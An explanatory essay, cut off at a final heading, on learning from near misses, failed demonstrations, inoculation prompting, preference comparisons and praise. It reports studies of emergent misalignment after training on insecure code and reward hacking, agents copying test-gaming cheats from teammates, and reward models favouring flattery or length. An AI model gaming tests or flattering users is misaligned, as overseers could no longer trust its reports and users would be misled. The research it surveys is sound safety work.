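In *Lecture 15* of his AI course at MIT, the computer scientist Patrick Winston imagines teaching a Martian what an arch is. The Martian sees two upright blocks with a third lying across them, but can't tell which features matter. The teacher puts the top block on the ground and says that this is not an arch. Only the support has changed, so the uprights must need to support the top. Then she puts the block back, pushes the uprights together and says that this isn't an arch either, so the uprights must not touch. Winston calls a counterexample this close to the real thing a near miss. He describes a program that learned this way, correcting its description of an arch after each example. Near misses made the description stricter, and further arches, such as one with a red top, made it looser.

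A bicycle is not an arch, but it differs from one in so many ways that a learner who had never seen an arch would learn almost nothing from it as a counterexample. Cakmak and Thomaz (2010), in *Optimality of Human Teachers for Robot Learners*, measured how well ordinary people choose counterexamples. Participants taught a robot what a "house" was by placing one paper shape above another. Each piece had a colour, a shape and a size, which made six features in total. A house needed a pink triangle on top and a square below, so only three of the six features mattered.

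The best possible lesson takes five examples. After the robot has seen one house, each of the six features may or may not matter, which leaves 2⁶ = 64 possible rules. A second house that differs in all three irrelevant features rules out every rule that mentions them, leaving 2³ = 8. The teacher then shows three near misses, each with one relevant feature changed, and each halves the number of rules, to 4, 2 and 1.

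Of 24 people who received no advice on how to teach, six taught the robot the exact rule, using about eleven examples on average. Only about a third of the counterexamples were as informative as they could have been. In a second experiment, the researchers explained the best strategy to ten people. Seven of them chose their positive examples well, but only one finished in five examples. The usual mistake was changing the same feature again, such as colour from yellow to green, after earlier examples had already established that the feature mattered.

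The students who taught rectangles in Shafto and colleagues' experiment did not have this trouble. They put nearly all their points outside the rectangle just beyond its edge. They could see on the board where a near miss belonged, whereas the robot's teachers had to remember which features they had already dealt with. Cakmak and Thomaz suggest that people supply the good examples and the robot ask about the near misses itself.

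Classroom research also gives mixed support for teaching with mistakes. In *The Effectiveness Of Comparing Correct and Incorrect Examples* (Durkin, 2009), 74 fourth- and fifth-grade pupils studied worked examples about the size of decimals. Those who compared a wrong solution with a right one learned more than those who compared two right ones, a result Durkin later published with Bethany Rittle-Johnson. *The Effectiveness of Incorrect Examples and Comparison When Learning About Decimal Magnitude* (Durkin, 2012) repeated the comparison with 342 pupils and found no overall advantage for wrong examples. Afterwards, about 36% of the pupils were still highly confident when they made errors.

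For people, mistakes are a modest supplement to correct examples. *A Framework for Learning From Erroneous Examples and Meta-Analysis of Empirical Research* (2025) combines 42 papers and finds that studying mistakes has an average benefit of 0.136 standard deviations, enough to move a typical learner from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. The benefit was larger when the lesson explained the error or prompted learners to explain it themselves. In a separate meta-analysis of 55 experiments, which the University of Delaware describes, worked examples with correct solutions produced larger gains than those with incorrect ones.

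### Using failures in training

Inverse reinforcement learning can use a failed demonstration as evidence about what the demonstrator was trying to avoid, whereas behaviour cloning would copy the failure. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure*, Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson (2016) point out that failures are readily available when a person learns a task by trial and error, and that some tasks are easier to fail on purpose than to do well.

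Their method describes each attempt by a set of measurements called features. For a robot carrying tea, these might be its speed and its distance from the edge of the table. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, and training has to find the weights. The standard method, which Shiarlis and colleagues extend, looks for weights under which the learner's average features match those of the successful demonstrations. Their version also favours policies that make the following sum large:

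Σ w_k z_k

Here z_k is the gap between the learner's average for feature k and the average in the failed demonstrations, and w_k is the weight on that gap. Suppose the failed attempts were as fast as the successful ones but passed closer to the edge. The gap in speed is then zero, so the failures teach the learner to stay away from the edge without changing its speed. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) explains that training concentrates on the successes first and the failures later. In simulation and on data from a real robot, the method learned faster and generalised better than one that used only successes, especially when there were few successes.

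The contrast between successful and failed demonstrations can teach in the same way as a near miss, but only because a person has prepared it. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) notes that someone must label every demonstration as a success or a failure, and that the relevant features must be known in advance. Some other methods don't need labels, but they work only if most of the demonstrations are expert and just a few are bad.

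Language models give every response a probability, and training can lower the probability of a bad one. Supervised fine-tuning minimises −log p, where p is the probability of the example. Reversing the sign would drive p towards 0, but training would keep pushing it down however small it became, because log p has no lower limit. A gentler alternative is to minimise −log(1 − p), which levels off once the response is improbable.

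In both cases the model learns only what to avoid. Suppose a model asked for 18 + 17 gives 25 a probability of 0.5, 34 a probability of 0.3 and the correct answer, 35, a probability of 0.2. If training eliminates 25 and keeps the ratio between the other two the same, 34 rises to 0.6 and 35 only to 0.4. Training on a pair of responses, one ranked above the other, also teaches the model which response to make more likely.

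A developer can also keep the bad text and label it. The developer puts one marker before good passages and another before bad ones, trains the model to predict all of the text, and always supplies the good marker when the model is in use. Korbak and colleagues tagged pretraining documents this way in 2023, according to the history of such markers in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026). The model still learns to produce the bad text, but in response to the bad marker. It can also learn grammar and facts from passages that nobody would want it to imitate.

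### When the label is missing

Unless a bad example is marked as bad, supervised fine-tuning treats it exactly like a good one. The resulting harm can spread far beyond the subject of the examples. Betley and colleagues showed this in 2025 by fine-tuning models to write code with security holes. The models also became more inclined to promote anti-human views. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, where "misalignment" means behaviour that conflicts with what the developers intend.

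In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) reproduced emergent misalignment with insecure code and with examples of reward hacking, which means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Very similar examples without the misbehaviour did not have this effect. More surprisingly, training a model to express harmless but unpopular tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos, also made it give more misaligned answers to unrelated questions, while training on popular tastes did not.

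One explanation is that the model infers what sort of character would write the examples, and training moves it towards that character. Insecure code that nobody asked for suggests an assistant who wants to harm the user. When the conversations in Betley and colleagues' data gave an educational reason for the insecure code, the wider misalignment was much weaker, even though the code was very similar. The recorder solos are harder to explain, because bad taste isn't malicious. Tan and colleagues suppose that the model still associates such answers with ill intent, and their attempts to prevent the effect give this idea some support.

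### Asking for the bad behaviour

Inoculation prompting resembles the educational version of the insecure code. The developer explicitly requests the unwanted behaviour in the prompt during training, then leaves that request out when the model is in use.

Tan and colleagues first tested the method on two harmless habits. They took short maths questions, rewrote the answers in Spanish and in capital letters, and fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on them. The model learned both habits. Then they repeated the training with "You always speak in Spanish" before every example and changed nothing else. When tested without that sentence, the resulting model answered new questions in English, often in capitals, though this training had included no English answers. In another test, half of the answers were in Spanish and half in French. The researchers put the sentence before only the Spanish examples, and the model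 reliably answered in French.

Including the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training greatly reduced emergent misalignment. Models trained on insecure code, reward hacking or unpopular tastes, such as a liking for recorder solos, gave far fewer misaligned answers but kept the narrow habit in each case. The sentence worked even for the recorder solos, which is the best evidence that the model had associated them with ill intent.

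Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) developed the technique independently in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting* and tried it on four kinds of flawed data. In one experiment, they trained a small model on programming answers that all cheated by returning the exact value a test expected. During training, they prompted it for code that passes the given test and fails on other inputs. With two of the four prompts they tried, the model wrote correct programs more often than it had before training. It had apparently learned to follow instructions and write valid code without making cheating its default. The other experiments concerned a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews, flattery in maths answers and abuse in online arguments, and most of the prompts helped there too.

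Tan and colleagues argue that asking for bad behaviour during training prevents the model from learning it because the prompt makes the examples less surprising. In the simplest case, a training step raises a word's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it. A Spanish word might have a probability of 0.01 without the prompt and 0.95 with it. The push towards Spanish then falls from 0.99 to 0.05, while the capitals, which the prompt doesn't mention, are as surprising as before.

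Several results fit this account. Wichers and colleagues found that the more strongly a prompt produced the bad behaviour before training, the better it tended to protect against it, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four tests. Tan and colleagues trained a model to associate the name Bob with Spanish and the name Alice with capital letters. Prompts that relied on such an association protected the model only after it had learned the association.

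But the small programming model that Wichers and colleagues used never cheated when a prompt asked it to, and the prompts still protected it. Perhaps they made cheating somewhat more likely, but still too rare to see. Another explanation, which Africa and Holmes credit to Riché and Warncke, is that a model partly ties whatever it learns to any fixed prompt present in training, so some of the effect disappears when the prompt is removed. This can't be the whole explanation, because prompts about unrelated matters worked much worse in both original papers. Both explanations could be partly right.

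The technique also depends on small details of wording. In one of Wichers and colleagues' tests, the instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced flattery, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it far less effective.

### What remains after inoculation

On either explanation, the model has seen the bad behaviour and may still be able to produce it. Tan and colleagues found that telling an inoculated model "You write insecure code" could bring back broad misalignment, even though that sentence had not appeared in training and mentions only bad code. Later work found that the weakness was general. Africa and Holmes report results by Dubiński and colleagues in which sentences that resembled the training prompt revived the misbehaviour even when they meant the opposite.

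Africa and Holmes tested inoculated models by giving them the training prompt again. The models were trained with an improved version of the technique that mixes in clean examples. In the informative comparisons, between 12 and 32% of their answers were misaligned. The researchers then replaced the English prompt with an invented word. They taught the unmodified model what the word meant, used it as the label during fine-tuning, and deleted it before release so that no user could type it. In the same comparisons, the English prompt now produced misaligned answers at most 8% of the time.

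This protection failed against flattery and harassment, and on two of the three models an attacker with access to the model's weights could bring back part of the behaviour. Africa and Holmes conclude that their method makes the behaviour hard to reach without deleting it. A competing method deletes the behaviour by confining what the model learns from bad examples to parameters that developers later remove. It let less bad behaviour through, but on two of the three models it also lost more of the good behaviour in the same data.

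Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, train a small removable addition to the model, called an adapter, to misbehave, and attach it during the rest of the training instead of using a prompt. This works even for behaviour that the model can't yet produce on request. In one experiment, every training answer was in French but written in a cipher. The models learned to speak French without reliably learning the cipher, although this training contained no ordinary French words. Ordinary inoculation prompting failed here because no prompt could get the model to use a cipher it didn't know. Across nine tests, the simplest adapter strongly suppressed bad behaviour, but it also suppressed more of the good behaviour than a prompt did. When Africa and Holmes tried it on reckless advice about extreme sports, it erased the good habit they wanted to keep.

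Reinforcement learning adds a difficulty because the model produces its own training examples. If a prompt invites cheating, the model tries it more often, and each cheat that works earns reward. Riché and colleagues list this as a known drawback of the technique. One variation avoids the problem by generating answers under a prompt that discourages cheating, then training the model on them as though the prompt had allowed cheating.

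The reported benefits of inoculation in RL depend on what researchers measure. Riché and colleagues cite a 75 to 90% reduction in the wider misalignment that follows from reward hacking, in the kind of RL a developer uses for its own products. Africa and Holmes cite a 2026 study by Wong and colleagues in which inoculation gave only partial protection against the reward hacking itself. A model can evidently keep cheating without becoming malicious in other ways. Anthropic has found inoculation useful enough to apply it in high-risk parts of training Claude Opus 4.6, and as a backup for Claude Mythos Preview.

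### Seeing a cheat rejected

A model can also learn from a bad example just by reading it, without any training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 AI agents, which are language models that can use tools such as a file reader. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a set of visible tests, one of which could be passed only by returning a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade writing code for particular test inputs and told agents to stop and report the problem if they couldn't do the task as specified. An agent cheated if it wrote code to return the wrong answer and pass that test.

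Only 7% of AI agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, they could read a record of their teammates' earlier programs, each marked as accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats did not reliably prevent more cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. In another, a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat's author reduced copying only from 96% to 68%.

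Vaid offers two explanations. The first is that agents may take an accepted cheat as permission. Some agents cited the acceptance in their written reasoning, and just telling lone agents that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests led 30 of 68 to cheat. The second is that agents learn a method from the cheat. When the record had no labels and didn't mention acceptance, 54 of 84 agents still copied the cheat, which was the only program they had seen pass every test. Agents who see the cheat rejected still learn how to do it.

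The word "rejected" also explained the fault poorly, because the automatic checks used in most of the experiments would have given the same label to an honest program that failed the faulty test. An honest teammate's warning in the team chat explained more, because it named both the faulty test and the rule. In the unlabelled record, the warning reduced cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18. When the system had already accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite the warning.

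The influence did not always last. Vaid also gave agents a second problem in the same conversation, this time with an empty record. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat during the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those whose first record had also been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread between neighbours on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second.

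Models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid tested no other Anthropic model, and cites a study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Models don't always copy the cheats they see, but a developer can't rely on labelling a cheat as rejected to prevent copying.

Winston's Martian can learn from "This is how not to do it" because it already has a good arch to compare with the bad one, so it can see what is wrong. Vaid's agents saw a cheat that worked, but no honest program that passed and usually no explanation. Lessons for a machine should therefore pair the bad solution with a good one and identify the difference. In supervised fine-tuning, if the bad example is part of the response that the model trains to reproduce, each update makes the model more likely to produce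 it, even if the next line calls it a mistake. It is safer to put the bad example in the prompt and use a correction as the response. Vaid leaves open whether accepted cheats that end up in training data would cause lasting misalignment, but Tan and colleagues' models had already become misaligned after training on examples of reward hacking.

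## Saying which of two options is better

Choosing the better of two options is often easier for a teacher than pairing a bad solution with a good one, because she doesn't need to know beforehand which is better or how they differ. It can also be easier than scoring. To mark a cup of tea out of ten, she has to decide what a seven tastes like, but she can taste two cups and say which is better, even if she couldn't have made either. Engineers have used such choices to train simulated robots and chatbots. The choices are easy to collect, but they don't include the teacher's reasons, so training can reward something she didn't mean to praise.

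### Comparing instead of marking

People who judge the same two things twice don't always give the same answer. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, explained this by supposing that a specimen of handwriting makes a slightly different impression each time someone looks at it. The impressions scatter around a typical value. When she compares two specimens, the difference between her impressions scatters too, with a standard deviation of

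√(s₁² + s₂² − 2r s₁s₂)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two impressions, and r is the correlation between them. In a generous mood she sees more merit than usual in both specimens, so r is positive and much of the mood's effect cancels out in the difference. Suppose s₁ and s₂ are both 1. If she marks the specimens on days when her moods are unrelated, r is 0 and the difference between her marks has a standard deviation of 1.41. If she looks at them together and r is 0.8, the standard deviation falls to 0.63.

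Thurstone also described the opposite effect, in which a fine specimen can make the one beside it look worse and so exaggerate the difference. For complicated things such as handwriting and children's drawings, he thought it safe to set r to zero. His law therefore explains how a comparison can be steadier than two separate marks, but doesn't guarantee that it will be.

People can also compare two options without agreeing on a scale. In *Learning from Human Feedback*, the roboticist Erdem Bıyık asks his audience how dark a patch of blue is, and then which of two blues is darker. Only the first question requires a shared idea of what "quite dark" means. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) say that, in their experience, people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, especially when judging simulated robots.

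Comparisons can teach a machine better than scores do, even when the judge never makes a mistake. Christiano and colleagues tested this with a simulated judge that reported either the exact score of a video clip or which of two clips scored higher. On the robot tasks, the machine learned much better from the comparisons, probably because the scores varied so much in size that they were hard to predict. On Atari games, where the researchers had already reduced the scores to little more than a plus or minus sign, neither method was consistently better.

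### What a contrast shows a learner

Schwartz and Bransford (1998) argue in *A Time for Telling* that contrasting cases make learners notice features they would otherwise miss. They use scissors as an example. Most people understand a sentence about a dressmaker cutting cloth with scissors, but few could draw the right pair. Seeing them beside a barber's scissors makes it easier to notice that one of the dressmaker's finger holes is larger. It fits two or three fingers, which steadies the hand when cutting on a flat table.

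In one experiment, adults learned names for the letters of an unfamiliar alphabet. Some had first spent 12 minutes copying the letters, and others had spent 10 minutes contrasting each letter with every other one. Those who had contrasted the letters learned the names faster, while those who had copied them did no better than people with no preparation.

People can notice a difference without understanding why it matters. In Schwartz and Bransford's three classroom studies, college students looked for contrasts among simplified psychology experiments and then heard a lecture or read a text that explained them. About a week later, they predicted the outcome of a new experiment more accurately than students who had only read about the contrasts before the lecture. They also did better than students who analysed the contrasts twice but got no explanation.

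What the teacher puts side by side also matters. A pupil can solve 3(x + 1) = 15 by multiplying out the bracket or by dividing both sides by 3 first. In 2007, Bethany Rittle-Johnson and Jon Star had seventh-graders study such pairs of solutions either together or one at a time. Those who compared them became better at solving equations and more flexible in choosing a method but, according to *It pays to compare*, gained no more conceptual understanding than the others.

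*Compared to what?* (Rittle-Johnson and Star, 2009), a follow-up with 162 pupils, found that comparing two methods on the same problem helped conceptual understanding and flexibility more than comparing two problems solved by one method. *Power of Comparison in Mathematics Instruction* (Rittle-Johnson, Star and Durkin, 2017) reviews five classroom studies and concludes that comparing methods made pupils in general more flexible, but improved conceptual knowledge mainly in those who already had some relevant knowledge.

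Developers of language models also keep the problem the same, usually by asking people to judge two answers to one request. But a pupil compares the two solutions to see what differs, while the standard reward model scores each answer separately. The human choice affects only the gap between the two scores.

### Turning choices into scores

The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952. If the reward model gives answer A the score r_A and answer B the score r_B, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

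P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

With scores of 2 for A and 1 for B, the probability that people prefer A is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same result, because only the gap matters. In chess, a gap in rating points likewise corresponds to a probability of winning. Thurstone's theory gives similar predictions. If each impression varies around its score with a standard deviation of 1, a gap of 1 means people prefer A 76% of the time.

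Training fits the scores by minimising −log P for the choice the person made. The push on each score is proportional to 1 − P, as with surprising words in fine-tuning. If the person prefers B, which had only a 27% chance, the push is 0.73. With a step size of 0.1, A falls from 2 to 1.93 and B rises from 1 to 1.07, and the predicted chance of preferring A drops from 73% to 70%. If the person had preferred A, the push would have been only 0.27 and the prediction would have risen to 74%. If people prefer A 73% of the time, the many small pushes and the few large ones balance, and the gap between the scores stays at 1.

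Changing the scores of A and B also changes the scores of every answer that resembles them, because the reward model computes all scores from the same millions of parameters. This lets the model generalise to answers nobody has judged, but it can also lead the model to give higher scores for the wrong feature.

When two options' scores differ by 10, the formula predicts that a person will choose the worse one about once in 22,000 comparisons, but people press the wrong button more often than that. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of choices were random, which keeps the predicted probability from rising above 95%. They also let people call two clips equally good, which pulls the clips' scores together, and discarded pairs that people said they couldn't compare.

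### Backflips and chatbots

In the experiments by Christiano and colleagues, people watched pairs of clips lasting one or two seconds and took three to five seconds to choose between them. The reward model learned from these choices while a simulated robot or game player trained to increase the predicted reward. About 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match ordinary RL with the true reward function on eight simulated robot tasks. Seven Atari games used 5,500 comparisons each, and the results were more mixed.

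The researchers also taught a one-legged robot to do repeated backflips using 900 comparisons, which took people less than an hour to make. They had no reward function for a backflip and couldn't demonstrate one with the robot's body, but people could tell which of two attempts was better.

The judging has to continue during training. When the researchers collected comparisons only at the start, a Pong-playing agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, and kept the ball in play endlessly. The early clips had taught the reward model only part of the goal, and the agent optimised that part. Asking people to compare clips of the agent's latest behaviour fills such gaps, for the same reason that DAgger has the teacher label situations the learner got itself into.

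OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3, which could continue text but often didn't follow instructions. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors. The contractors first wrote example responses for supervised fine-tuning, which used about 13,000 prompts. They then ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each of another 33,000 prompts. The researchers trained a reward model on those rankings and used its scores for RL on 31,000 further prompts, without human labels.

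Ranking is an efficient way to collect comparisons, since ranking nine answers gives 36 pairs. Many of these pairs are redundant, because if A beats B and B beats C, learning that A beats C adds nothing. When the researchers shuffled the pairs as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted after one pass through the data, so they processed all the pairs from each prompt together.

People preferred the answers of the resulting model, InstructGPT, over those of GPT-3 85% of the time. They even preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Contractors who had supplied no training data liked the new models about as much as those who had. But training on comparisons made the model worse at some standard language tests, and the researchers had to mix in ordinary pretraining text to recover most of the loss.

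### Skipping the reward model

RL would happily drive the policy towards strange answers that the reward model overrates. InstructGPT's training therefore included a penalty for moving away from the model it started with, which developers call the reference model. The policy maximises

average reward − β × (distance from the reference model)

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, and β sets the strength of the penalty. This problem has an exact solution. For each answer y, the best policy has the probability

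π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where π_ref is the reference model and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can compute Z for a language model, because it is a sum over every possible answer. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to avoid it. They rearranged the equation to express the reward in terms of the policy:

r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z

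The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, and Z is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels. The probability that a person prefers the winning answer w to the losing answer l becomes 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where

d = β log(π(w)/π_ref(w)) − β log(π(l)/π_ref(l))

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the policy to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula. It needs no separate reward model, because it scores an answer by how much the answer's probability has changed since training began. Each update makes w more likely relative to l, and the update is stronger when the policy ranks the pair the wrong way round. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without this weighting.

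Direct preference optimization (DPO) matched or beat RL in tests on summaries and single-turn dialogue, using models of up to 6 billion parameters. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits it with much simpler and more stable training. But in its basic form, DPO uses a fixed set of comparisons, so people don't judge the new habits the model acquires during training. The formula also depends only on relative changes, so the probability of both answers can fall, as long as the losing one's falls further.

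### How a slight preference becomes a habit

The exact solution also shows what happens to a small bias in the judges. Suppose two answers are equally correct and equally likely under the reference model, but one is longer, and people choose the longer one 60% of the time. An accurate reward model gives it a score higher by log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. The best policy then favours the longer answer by odds of

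(0.6/0.4)^(1/β)

With β = 1, the policy writes the longer answer 60% of the time, which is how often people choose it. With β = 0.1, the odds are 58 to 1, so it writes the longer answer about 98% of the time. A preference that judges hardly notice in themselves can therefore become the model's normal behaviour. DPO is designed to produce the same policy, so it has the same effect.

A comparison records which answer a person preferred but not why, so a reward model can easily learn to reward length by accident. People often prefer thorough answers, which are often longer, so the model can predict many of their choices from length alone. It can learn to reward confidence in the same way if the confident answers in the training pairs are usually right. It can learn to reward flattery more directly, because someone who asks about her own essay may simply prefer the answer that praises it.

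Comparisons can reward false beliefs, as they can reward flattery. Rafailov and colleagues observe that developers want a model to know about a misconception that half the population holds, but not to assert it half the time. Yet if 60% of the judges hold the misconception and choose accordingly, the false answer gets the higher score, and training can then amplify it as it amplified length.

Ouyang and colleagues report mixed results for InstructGPT. It sometimes gave long, hedging answers to simple questions and failed to notice false premises, but when a task required it to stick to a supplied text, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Comparisons evidently do not have to reward confident invention. Unlike a casual user choosing between two replies, however, the contractors who made these comparisons had passed a screening test, and had detailed instructions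 and a chat room where they could ask the researchers questions.

Collecting more comparisons averages out random mistakes but does not remove such a bias. If raters share a preference for length, the reward model learns it as part of what people want. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for this kind of learning, points out that the usual Bradley-Terry fit does not account for a teacher's systematic biases and so can infer the wrong preferences.

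### At most one bit

A choice between two options conveys at most one bit of information, the amount in a fair coin toss, and less if the choice is unreliable. In Bıyık's example, someone who misreports a coin toss 5% of the time conveys 0.71 bits. The contractors who trained InstructGPT agreed with one another 73% of the time. If every pair of options had a right answer and the contractors erred independently, each would be wrong in about 16% of cases, and a single choice would convey little more than a third of a bit.

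A choice between two answers doesn't show what the person meant by "better." Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to put helpfulness first when judging training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The same person could therefore prefer one answer during training and the other during evaluation. A reward model given only those choices can't distinguish a change in priorities from a mistake.

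A machine can learn more from each answer if the pairs are chosen carefully. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models at once and asked people to compare pairs of clips on which the models disagreed. Disagreement was a crude measure of how informative a question would be, and on some tasks this method did worse than choosing pairs at random. One risk is that the machine may be most uncertain about two options that a person can't tell apart either. Bıyık's slides therefore describe a rule for choosing pairs where the machine is unsure of the answer but the person is likely to be sure.

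Another way to get more comparisons is to have AI models make them instead of people. Rafailov and colleagues describe work in which language models judge answers for qualities such as harmlessness, and people supply only a written rubric. Bıyık's 2025 conference talk on robotics, *Efficient Robot Learning via Interaction with Humans*, includes large pretrained models among the ways to collect comparisons more efficiently. A rubric lets the developer specify what "better" should mean. But if the learner receives only the judge's choice, it still doesn't get the reason for that choice. A judge that slightly prefers long answers will also do so in every batch it labels.

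### Saying what would make it better

Teachers usually say more than which option is better. They add that the tea is too weak, or that the robot should keep away from the stove. *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (Yang, Jun and colleagues, 2024) presents a reward-learning method based on such remarks. A person watches one robot movement instead of two and says how it should change.

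The robot first has to learn what the remarks mean. The researchers collected pairs of movements, each with a sentence describing how the second differed from the first, such as "move faster". A neural network turns each movement into a list of numbers, φ, and a language model turns the sentence into another list, ψ. Training adjusts these lists until ψ points in the same direction as the difference between the two movements' φ lists. In two simulated environments, the match was right for 85% and 83% of new examples.

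When a user then says "move farther from the stove" about a movement φ, the robot adds the remark, ψ, to φ and gets φ + ψ, an imaginary movement that is farther from the stove. The Bradley-Terry formula can now treat the remark as a choice of φ + ψ over φ. Because the user mentioned the stove when she could have complained about the arm's speed or height, the method infers that she would also prefer φ + ψ to the movements that other remarks would have produced, and it trains on those comparisons as well.

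That inference assumes the user is a teacher who picks the most useful thing to say. The same assumption failed for pedagogic learners watching human demonstrations, but it seems safer here because people who volunteer a correction usually mention what bothers them. In simulation, using both kinds of comparison worked better than using either alone. However, the simulated users were programmed to comment most often on the changes that would help most, so the result does not show how well the assumption fits real people.

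Ten people also tried the method on a real robot arm, which had to fetch a spoon without passing over a pan. Each gave 20 remarks and, separately, 20 ordinary comparisons. The movements the robot chose after learning from remarks received significantly better ratings over the session. Giving a remark took 11% less time than making a comparison, even though people had to type it, because they had only one movement to watch. Nine of the ten were satisfied with how quickly remarks worked, compared with one for comparisons. But eight found comparisons convenient, compared with six for remarks.

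The study was small, and the average rating for the remarks method dipped between the fifth and tenth remarks. The robot also understood remarks only about objects in its training data. A user who wanted it to avoid a new obstacle could still have shown which of two movements she preferred, but the robot would not have understood her explanation.

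## Praise and punishment as a message or as a reward

Teachers often say only "good" or "no" while a learner works. Psychologists call this evaluative feedback, and it includes hugging a toddler who uses the toilet and scolding a dog that tramples the flowers. It takes less effort than a specific remark, and the teacher doesn't need a second option to compare. An engineer can record it as a number and use it as the reward in reinforcement learning (RL), but most people don't praise in a way that suits a learner that maximises reward.

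*Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes two ways to interpret praise. A child who gets a sticker for using the toilet may conclude that this is a good way to get stickers, or that it is the right thing to do, because her parents don't give stickers without a reason.

### Two kinds of learner

A reward-maximising learner treats feedback as something to collect. It values an action a in situation s at

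Q(s, a) = f₀ + γf₁ + γ²f₂ + …

where f₀ is the feedback for that action, and f₁, f₂ and so on are what it expects for later steps if it chooses them as well as it can. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much it cares about the future. In each situation it takes the action with the highest Q.

Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, describe the alternative as an action-signalling learner. It tries to infer π*, the policy that the teacher has in mind:

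P(π* | h) ∝ P(π*) × P(f₁ | s₁, a₁, π*) × P(f₂ | s₂, a₂, π*) × …

Here h is everything that has happened so far, and each factor is the probability that a teacher with that policy in mind would have given that feedback. The learner then takes the action that is most likely to be correct. Suppose two routes start out equally likely to be correct, and teachers praise nine in ten correct steps and one in ten wrong ones. If the learner is praised for a step that belongs only to the first route, the probability of that route rises to 0.9. Praise for the same step a second time raises it to about 0.99. More praise makes the learner more certain, but the learner has no reason to repeat the step just to be praised again.

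The two learners behave alike when the lesson is a single action, such as pressing a lever once, or when γ is 0. They can differ when a task has several steps and the learner can return to an earlier one.

### The dog that walks in circles

Ho and colleagues built a task of this kind. A virtual dog starts in the bottom left corner of a nine-tile yard. A path leads two tiles up and then two tiles right, into the house. The other four tiles are a garden, where the dog must not go. Teachers respond to each step on a scale from −1 (a mild electric shock) to +1 (a few treats), with scolding at −0.5 and praise at +0.5.

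Suppose the owner praises each correct step (worth 0.5), scolds each wrong one (−0.5) and gives treats at the door (1). A dog that walks straight in earns 3 × 0.5 + 1 = 2.5, and the round ends. Another dog stops one tile short of the house, turns down through the garden and walks back to the start. It is praised for three steps along the path, scolded twice in the garden and praised for leaving the garden, so it earns 4 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 1 per lap. After three laps it has earned more than the dog that went in, and it can keep collecting reward by repeating the lap. Such a loop is called a positive reward cycle.

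Harsher punishment doesn't necessarily help. If the owner gives a shock for each step in the garden, the long loop earns nothing, but a shorter one that crosses a single garden tile still earns 3 × 0.5 − 1 = 0.5 per lap. The owner could give the reward only for entering the house, or follow a shaping rule, explained in the next section, that rewards progress without creating cycles.

In the first experiment, 39 people gave feedback to 24 dogs. Each dog made one move, and together the moves covered every possible step. For 36 of the 39 people, the feedback for the six steps of the long loop added up to more than zero, and the average was +1.20. Most participants thought dogs cared about such totals, since 35 of them said that a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all.

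Ho and colleagues sorted the participants by how they gave feedback. Seventeen broadly praised correct steps and punished wrong ones, as the action-signalling account predicts. Another 17 praised any step along the path, even one leading away from the house, so a dog could earn praise by pacing back and forth. Neither account had predicted this second pattern. Only one participant gave feedback suited to a reward-maximising dog.

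A second experiment tested whether teachers correct the problem as the dog improves. In it, 37 people trained one dog for eight game days. The dog ignored them and followed a script in which it improved, did the task perfectly for two days and then walked the long loop. Twenty-four people still gave it a net reward for the loop, and the average was +0.67. When the researchers extended the script to seven perfect days, the average fell to +0.19, which was not statistically different from zero. People had gradually praised the dog less for correct steps, but they never stopped. They may have been removing an incentive to circle, or they may have felt that a dog that knew the way needed less guidance.

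### When the learner responds

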